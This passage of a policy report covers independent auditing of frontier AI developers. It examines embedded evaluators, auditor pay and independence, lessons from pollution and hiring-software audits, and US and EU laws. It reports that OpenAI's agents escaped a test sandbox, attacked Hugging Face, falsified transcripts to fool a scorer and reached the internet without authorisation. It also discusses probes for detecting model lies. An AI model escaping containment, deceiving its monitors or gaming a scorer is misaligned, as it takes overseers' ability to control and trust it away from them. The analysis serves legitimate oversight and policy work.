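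The companies worry that evaluators could carry trade secrets to a rival. One source said the talks covered having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. If that ban applied to whole organisations, METR could not work inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few others have comparable experience. Still, the worry about leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

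Secrets are hard to separate from safety evidence because details of how a company trains a model, and with how much computation, are useful to competitors and also help an evaluator judge the risk. More than 200 researchers signed a letter calling for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

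### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR during the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. He said OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) gives both accounts.

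The three believe OpenAI's stated reasons were a pretext. Korbak thinks the real reason was that he had repeatedly warned that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, the three urged the company to keep working with outside researchers and said the dismissals had frightened former colleagues.

OpenAI's research leaders said an investigation had found that the three fired researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. In their full statement, published in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they referred to a breach beyond what the three had described, denied that raising safety concerns played any part, and agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI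 Fires Three Safety Researchers*, had earlier reported that the three were accused of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

OpenAI has not published its evidence, and nobody has independently confirmed what its managers told the researchers, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni worried OpenAI would use the firings to end its relationship with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR the following month.

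The dismissals may still make embedded evaluation less effective. Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and an employee who isn't sure what counts as sensitive now has a strong reason to say nothing. OpenAI's list of approved contacts gives the people on it clearer permission to talk, but it does little for someone who has noticed a problem and isn't on the list.

### Pay, independence and team size

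METR takes no payment for its risk assessments and relies on donations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Refusing fees removes a conflict of interest that can greatly affect an auditor's findings. Pollution auditors in India reported more accurately when an experiment stopped factories from choosing and paying them.

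Developers have still given METR valuable access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations, according to METR's *Featured Research*. If Anthropic or OpenAI ended the relationship, METR could lose much of the work that makes it influential, though it wouldn't go bankrupt. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

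Other evaluators have commercial interests. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Mowshowitz says The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but an evaluator that might one day sell itself to the company it evaluates has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Brundage and colleagues recommend mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers.

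Even a fully independent team may be too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents. Anthropic compared its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners work for a regulator that the bank cannot dismiss, and Krell notes that they come in whole teams with decades of established procedure.

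John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, quoted in the same article, called the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. The pilot at OpenAI supports part of each view. Two people found real weaknesses in three weeks, so a small team can show that a problem exists, but it is much less able to show that no serious problem remains. Apollo's team will have about 500 working days at OpenAI, far more than the 18 that three researchers spent there investigating the Hugging Face attack, but those days have to cover training, testing and internal use.

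### What access buys an auditor

Evaluators usually ask for more access, and companies resist. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tried to measure how much access helps. They built small neural networks, called probes, to play the auditor, and varied three resources:

- **Access** ran from the model's final answer alone to the numbers in its hidden layers, the stages of processing between input and output.
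- **Data** was the number of queries or transcripts available to the auditor.
- **Compute** was the size of the probe.

In one task, the auditor estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) as models to audit. A larger probe reduced the average error in the estimate by 0.02 to 0.10, and with reasonably large probes, more queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's answers, which an auditor can see without looking inside the model.

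In another task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and scored the auditor by the chance that it would rate a manipulated response as more suspicious than an honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An auditor that saw only final answers scored about 0.5, however much data or compute it had. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little.

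The remaining task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. Using the same kind of score, Goyal and colleagues found that one hidden layer was worth more than a thirtyfold increase in data:

| Access | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Each further layer added 0.01 or less, but the benefit varied between models. With only the text of the reply, the auditor scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma, so an access rule based on one model could be wrong for another.

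The probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one setting, where a model under pressure departed from its usual answer, the scores for Llama and Mistral were no better than chance. More data often made these results slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had fit the original lies too closely. An evaluator inside a company could have the same problem if a model deceives its developers in a new way.

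These numbers don't transfer directly to Anthropic or OpenAI. The small classifiers worked on five input features and synthetic data, while a frontier model may write millions of words of reasoning and act on real systems. The four language models are closer to frontier models, but smaller. The researchers trained the probes on an existing dataset, Liars' Bench, using examples in which the models lied because they were told to. The dataset labels each answer as honest or a lie, but an embedded evaluator often won't know which answers are lies. The experiment also didn't test access to staff, internal messages or records of past decisions, which are the main subjects of dispute at OpenAI.

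The task with the dishonest developer is still relevant to embedded evaluation because, if a company can choose which outputs an outsider sees, asking for more outputs may not expose the deception. But for questions about a model's average behaviour, many outside testers with ordinary access and enough computing power may do as well as a few evaluators inside the company.

On the second question, the embedded arrangements are a closer independent check than earlier outside reviews, and METR's terms at Anthropic come nearest to AAL-2. The arrangements fail the third because neither company has promised to delay or change a model if an evaluator objects, and the fourth because both companies choose their evaluators and limit their access. On the sixth, the fixes made after the pilot at OpenAI are promising, but the new arrangements have not yet produced comparable evidence.

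## What audits did in other industries

Frontier AI has had too few audits for anyone to measure their effect. Other industries have used outside auditors for decades, and in one of them researchers ran a randomised experiment on how the auditors were chosen, paid and checked.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required yearly outside audits of its more polluting factories. Each factory hires and pays its own auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the smoke and wastewater, and reports to the factory and the state regulator. Under the rules, an audit firm can't work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and it can lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

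Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that hardly anyone trusted the audit system they studied. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken. The regulator thought the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them only cursorily.

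With the regulator's help, the researchers changed the system for a random half of 473 factories in 2009 and 2010:

- **Selection.** The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, and a factory had to use the one it got.
- **Payment.** A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
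- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate got 35,000.

The researchers also sent the same colleges to re-check factories still under the usual system, without warning the auditors that their work might be re-checked. For particulate matter (soot and dust), auditors had reported 93% of these factories as within the legal limit, but the re-checks found only 41% within it. Auditors put 73% of the factories at between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously low. The re-checks found 19% in that range.

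Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the usual system falsely showed compliance. The reforms cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement can't have come only from recruiting more honest firms.

### Less pollution, but little more compliance

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the factories' actual emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (95% confidence interval about 0.02 to 0.41). Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the estimated reduction comes from a few extremely dirty factories under the usual system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and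 0.14, although they had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

The share of readings within the legal limit was 57% under the usual system and about three percentage points higher under the new one, a difference that could easily be chance. The factories that reduced their pollution were the worst polluters, and many were so far above the limit that they could improve a great deal and still break the law.

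The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, the regulator issued a closure notice or cut off the factory's electricity over 70% of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10% of the time. More honest audits therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to change, but gave the others very little reason to.

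The experiment tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the money mattered, but every auditor in the reformed group got the new terms at the same time. About 30% of the factories filed no audit in a given year, and the reforms didn't clearly change that. The results cover only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that re-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors.

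### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. Employers that use certain automated tools to choose job applicants must have the tools independently audited for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell applicants about the tools. The main measure is the impact ratio, which divides each group's success rate by that of the most successful group. If software passes 60% of men and 42% of women, the ratio for women is 42 ÷ 60 = 0.7. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

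For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the audits as job applicants would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if it "substantially" assists or replaces human judgment. Under the city's rules, that means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software while only one of them has to audit it, and each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. Of 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said it didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether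 the employer is exempt or breaking the law.

The published results also look suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues report that several audit firms, interviewed for the companion study *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer could have a financial reason to withhold an audit, since the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, while published evidence of bias could help someone win a discrimination case that costs the employer much more.

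More audits appeared later, but *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found only 116 by early November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. Many of the audited tools could have fallen below the 0.8 mark once the researchers allowed for applicants whose sex or race was missing from the data.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". The city department that enforces the law had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaints line never reached the department. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of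 NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The law firm, which advises employers on such rules, expects tougher enforcement.

The law has changed some behaviour. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York. Nobody knows whether this made its hiring fairer, because the law doesn't require comparable figures for human recruiters.

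### Inspecting the accountants

Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors. Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, more than half of it for non-audit work, and approved accounts that hid large debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect audit firms and fine them for poor work. Congress still let companies choose their auditors and declined to make them change auditors regularly, although three former heads of the US securities regulator had supported regular changes.

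*Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared US-listed foreign companies whose auditors were open to these inspections with those whose auditors weren't because a foreign government barred the American inspectors. Auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might go out of business and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

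The comparison is useful because governments, not the auditors, decided who could be inspected. But countries that admitted inspectors may have differed in other ways. The measures are also indirect, because Lamoreaux had no second set of accurate accounts to compare with the published ones, whereas the researchers in Gujarat had re-checks.

Scandals show that a paid auditor can miss or tolerate an enormous fraud, but not how often this happens. Credit ratings offer a better comparison. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of companies rated by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. Inspecting auditors' work doesn't remove their incentive to please the client, but it gives them something to lose by doing so.

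### Choosing and paying AI auditors

Auditors have a reason to please their clients in any industry, so the lesson about how auditors are chosen and paid should apply to AI. The immediate gain from changing these arrangements would probably be smaller than in Gujarat, because many auditors there were inventing data and there is no comparable evidence against the main AI evaluators. The danger would increase if the law required AI audits and developers began looking for the cheapest or most lenient firm.

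A central fund would do little for METR, which already refuses fees but still needs developers to grant it access. Random assignment would help because a developer could no longer turn away a critical evaluator. But AI has only a few experienced evaluators, with different specialities, whereas Gujarat had dozens of certified firms that could all do the same job. A regulator could instead appoint evaluators for their expertise and forbid developers to dismiss them. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs, as an evaluator would at an AI company.

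### Measuring a model twice

In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and expect a similar result. In one respect, a stored copy of an AI model is easier to re-check than a chimney, because it doesn't change from week to week. But scores depend on how testers elicit the model's capabilities, so two honest and careful teams can get different results.

For that reason, paying auditors for accuracy doesn't transfer well to AI. Gujarat paid auditors more when their results matched the re-check. An AI evaluator paid this way could lose money for finding a dangerous ability that the second team missed.

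One alternative is to test the evaluators on a problem with a known answer. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the person paying an inspector randomly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could give evaluators a model trained to hide a dangerous ability and count how many find it. Finding the ability would show that an evaluator is competent, though a planted ability may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

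Much of an AI audit concerns ordinary facts that a second team can check, such as whether the company ran the tests listed in its policy, who could copy the model's weights, and how long staff took to respond to an alert. Re-checks should work almost as well for these facts as they did for pollution. Inspectors could also review an AI auditor's records, as the PCAOB reviews an accountant's.

Re-checks of AI audits would have to be more frequent than those in Gujarat. Each reading there had a 20% chance of being re-checked, so an auditor who invented ten readings had about an 11% chance of escaping all re-checks (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11), assuming independent draws. At the same rate, an AI auditor who writes one report a year would escape re-checks in four years out of five. There are only about a dozen leading developers, so a regulator could re-check something in every audit.

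### Limits and penalties

Gujarat limited particulate matter to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and accountants work to detailed standards that took decades to develop. There is no comparable agreement on how much help with making a pathogen is too much for an AI model to give. Exact measurement doesn't make up for a missing limit, since an employer can publish a terrible impact ratio and still comply with Local Law 144.

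A clear limit tempts people to report results just below it. Readings in Gujarat clustered just under the limit, and Karnofsky described a similar pressure inside Anthropic. The developer therefore shouldn't have the final say on whether a model has crossed a threshold. It also shouldn't decide whether the rule applies at all, which was the main flaw in New York.

The lesson about penalties applies most directly to AI. Factories in Gujarat responded to better audits because the regulator could shut them down, and even then the response came mainly from the worst polluters. An equally honest audit of an AI developer would have much less effect unless a law or contract attached consequences to the findings.

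The Gujarat experiment ended by measuring the harm itself, which a study of catastrophic risk can't do. A regulator could still randomise re-checks within each company and test whether the re-checks make that company's reports more accurate.

The Gujarat experiment answers the sixth question well for pollution. It found that audits changed behaviour once the factories no longer controlled the auditors and someone re-checked the results. Local Law 144 fails on the first question because outsiders often can't recognise a breach, and on the fourth because an employer can in effect exempt itself.

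## Laws that require transparency, audits or outside evaluation

New York City's hiring law failed partly because employers could decide it didn't apply to them. State laws on frontier AI make that harder by using training compute and revenue to define which companies they cover. But they let each developer write the safety framework it must follow.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework and comply with it (AGORA, *California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risk from models that only its own staff use. The company can change the framework at any time, provided it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

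A large developer must also publish a transparency report with each new model, summarising its risk assessments and stating how far outside evaluators were involved. It could apparently comply by stating that none were. The report is due only when a developer makes a model available to third parties, so the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack didn't need one. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses.

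SB 53 also protects employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so an employee who took the same concern to METR would have to look for protection in other laws.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Earlier drafts included third-party audits, but the final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York goes further than California on registration. According to the legislative summary site PolicyRisk, a large developer can't develop or run a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of oversight costs, and a missing or false disclosure can cost it $1,000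 a day.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to retain an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from 1 January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* calls this the first such requirement in American law. The summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* shows that the bill also covers what the auditor can see, how long records are kept and what the developer must publish.

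### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce those risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. These duties began on 2 August 2025. On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines. It can also evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts to do so, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. California's SB 53 gives the state no comparable power to take a model off the market.

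Companies can sign a Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. Its safety chapter requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk, in addition to running their own tests. A company is exempt from outside testing if its model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. Because few qualified evaluators exist, the second exception could excuse many companies unless the Commission examines how hard they looked.

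| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the full duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with revenue above $500 million | The same | Large frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Main duties | Publish and follow a framework; report on new models | Similar, plus registration and fees | Similar to California, plus yearly audits | Evaluate models, reduce risks, secure models |
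| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Required outside check | None | None | Independent audit | Outside evaluation under the Code, with exceptions |
| Who enforces | Attorney general | Attorney general and a state office | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Reportedly $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
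| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

The legislation tracker BillTrack50 lists the New York fines, and Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) gives the Illinois deadline. The Illinois fine is less certain because the website Tech Jacks Solutions reported it before the governor signed the bill and warned that it needed checking against the bill's text.

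A company that breaks its framework risks a fine, so the size of the fines matters. Gallagher put Anthropic's revenue at nearly $20 billion a year in early 2026. At that rate, a $1 million fine would equal about 26 minutes of revenue, while a fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $600 million.

The Commission's powers were only four months old in early December 2026, so it is too early to judge their effect on developers' decisions. They may also help regulators elsewhere. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out that the Act allows the EU to share confidential information with other countries under suitable agreements, which could let the US government learn about an American company from the EU.

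### Why the Hugging Face attack may not have been reportable

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", and the statute defines four kinds:

1. Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law sets the bar for a catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident.
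3. Developers lose control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the first definition would not require the developer to report the theft until someone was hurt. New York and Illinois use the same four definitions, according to Arnold and Llerena.

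Nobody died or was injured in the July attack, and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth definition could apply. The statute excludes evaluations designed to elicit deception against the developer, but OpenAI's benchmark was designed to measure hacking ability. Arnold and Llerena therefore think this part of the definition was arguably met. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly than the statute does, reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

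They were less sure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The outside inquiry later found falsified transcripts and concluded that most of the agents were trying to fool a scorer, which makes the case for deception much stronger. The remaining obstacle is whether the attack showed a "materially increased" risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. A company could honestly say no, since a break-in at one software company causes far less harm than either.

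The state needs details to decide whether an incident shows increased catastrophic risk, but the developer has to provide them only if the incident does show increased risk. The developer is also the first to judge whether it has to report.

A duty to report would have added little in this case. OpenAI disclosed its role the day after it connected its agents to the attack, well within 15 days. On California's form, a company gives the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the model was in internal use. The report would have been exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the public will see only yearly totals with the companies' names removed. More is probably lost when a company doesn't disclose an incident, such as the agents' unauthorised internet access that OpenAI noticed in May.

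Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report events that would change outsiders' understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking or biological abilities, and security failures, even if no one was hurt. To keep this manageable, a company could send a brief notice at first and a fuller account after containing the problem, and report less serious events periodically. They also want regulators to have the power to investigate and to update the rules. The text of New York's law published by the New York State Senate includes a section on rulemaking authority, which may make the law easier to adapt than California's.

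In August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the attack. He has an interest in showing that the veto was a mistake, but OpenAI's request supports his more basic point that SB 53 is too narrow.

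### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The title page of his office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws that are not about AI. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other law covers public nuisances, which are harms to a community or a considerable number of people. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful practices, the state could still try to use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim under that law.

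California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped before the July attack. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (International Business Times UK, 2026) reports that other incidents in the complaint include access to non-public data from Australian government websites. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

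California alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. International Business Times UK cautions that these are cases OpenAI reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that some may have involved only an agent reaching a website it should not have. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If so, the state may not know how serious most of them were.

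At least one passage of the complaint simplifies a disputed history. It says that, by OpenAI's account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company itself found the first link to the attack and then contacted Hugging Face. In both versions, OpenAI discovered the attack a week after it ended, which is more damaging than how it found out.

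California wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, make it give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both named OpenAI entities, the penalties would come to $400,000. The total could be far higher if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people who received a misleading statement. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the money, because OpenAI could not rewrite it as it can a safety framework.

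OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed break-ins too, so his complaint has some merit. But it isn't a defence to a charge of misleading the public, and OpenAI's agents carried out the largest known attack. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that when disclosure is voluntary, companies that share more attract more scrutiny. A broader reporting duty would reduce that disadvantage.

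Bonta's suit was part of wider pressure on OpenAI. A coalition of state attorneys general had demanded information from the company in the summer, according to *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office. OpenAI announced its agreements with four outside evaluators on the day California sued. It was already negotiating with evaluators in early October, so the lawsuit can't have started the negotiations, although the investigation may have made OpenAI more eager to finish them. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House accord.

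Of the three state laws, only SB 53 has been in force long enough to be enforced. The dispute over safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex offered an early chance to test the law about a month after it took effect, because a company that fails to comply with its own framework violates the law. Only the attorney general can bring such a case. Mission Local reports that state lawmakers consider it "unclear" whether AI companies are following the law at all.

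### Does a compulsory framework bind its author?

Supporters of SB 53 can argue that it made companies' promises legally binding. Since 2026, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework or for misleading the public about whether it complied, whereas before it faced only embarrassment. When xAI released a coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying, no law required it to respect that limit. If the limit were in xAI's published framework, the attorney general would have an obvious case against the same conduct today.

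Gallagher argues that SB 53 gives companies a reason to leave such limits out. Anthropic endorsed the law and suggested that it would make all companies spell out how they handle risk. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this framework as having tiers of risk but no binding safeguards attached, and as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, which stayed voluntary.

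Keeping the two documents separate made legal sense for Anthropic. If a law penalizes companies for breaking their own frameworks, a company that promises more has more ways to incur a penalty. The separation may even have allowed Anthropic to keep more ambitious goals in the voluntary document. But it also meant that the law didn't stop Anthropic in February 2026 from dropping its pledge to pause.

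One company's choice shows that the feared response is possible, even at the developer with the strongest reputation for caution, but it doesn't show how the law affected frameworks in general. Companies could respond this way without acting in bad faith, since a careful lawyer would give any of them the same advice.

The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, says SB 53's lack of detailed requirements is arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to write good standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write the technical standards but doesn't want companies to write their own either. She points to American accounting, where a nonprofit body of experts, supervised by a federal regulator, writes the rules for company accounts. A similar body could set the minimum contents of a safety framework and revise them each year. Legislators could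 also require a company to give notice before it weakens a safeguard, instead of allowing it 30 days to explain the change afterwards.

### Compliance reviews and who conducts them

A third-party compliance review checks whether a company is following its own safety framework. Homewood and colleagues (2025), in *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, argue that such reviews can make companies more likely to comply and give employees, investors and the public a reason to believe them. They also warn that reviewers could leak secrets, that reviews cost money, and that a bad result could damage a company's reputation. Good practice from other industries can reduce these problems but not remove them.

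The paper sets out six design choices: who conducts the review, what information the reviewer can use, how to judge compliance, what to publish, how the findings should affect development and release, and when to do the review. For each, it describes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive approaches. A weak choice on one can undo a good choice on another. For example, if a reviewer had full access to a company's records but reported only to the managers who approved the release, the company would learn a great deal, but nobody else would have more reason to trust it.

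Illinois requires a review every year, an interval that suits financial accounts better than AI. In 2026, within a month of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it was cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. At that pace, a yearly auditor would often be examining decisions about models that customers no longer use. The audit could still reveal a pattern of missed tests, but to affect a particular release, a reviewer would have to be present when the company made the decision.

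A compliance review also can't make up for a framework that requires little. Gallagher expects that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, because the company designed the document to be easy to comply with. The Illinois law could therefore produce accurate, favourable reports about companies that had promised little.

### Would approved private auditors be independent?

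Some reformers want private bodies to do more than check compliance. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed "regulatory markets." The government would set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk, and license private bodies to develop methods for achieving them. Developers would choose among these bodies.

The California bill SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certification would have given a developer some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by its models. AB 1405, from the same legislative session, proposed a state register of AI auditors and rules on their conduct.

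The main arguments for private bodies are their skill and speed. These bodies could pay more than a state agency, hire people from the industry and change their tests in weeks. Competition might also lead them to find cheaper ways to reach the same level of safety. A government that tried to build this expertise itself could spend years recruiting and still fall behind.

Licensed private regulators might compete on leniency. A developer that can choose its regulator has a strong incentive to choose a lenient one, and legal protection for certified developers would make a lenient regulator's certificate more valuable. The experiment with pollution auditors in India is strong evidence that letting firms choose and pay their auditors distorts the reports. Supporters can reply that the government would revoke the licence of a body that let its clients take excessive risks. But while a regulator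 can detect excess pollution in a river, a failure to control catastrophic risk may go unnoticed until the catastrophe happens. To revoke licences in time, the government would have to re-check the private bodies' work, which requires some of the expertise the scheme was meant to save it from hiring.

A register of auditors would make it easier to trace conflicts of interest and misconduct, but it would not change who pays the auditors. Illinois's law has the same weakness, because the developer retains the auditor. Audits would be more credible, for about the same cost, if the state chose the auditor and developers paid through a common fund. There is a precedent for the funding part, since New York's law will charge developers fees from January 2027 to pay for oversight.

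### Cost, smaller firms and the shortage of auditors

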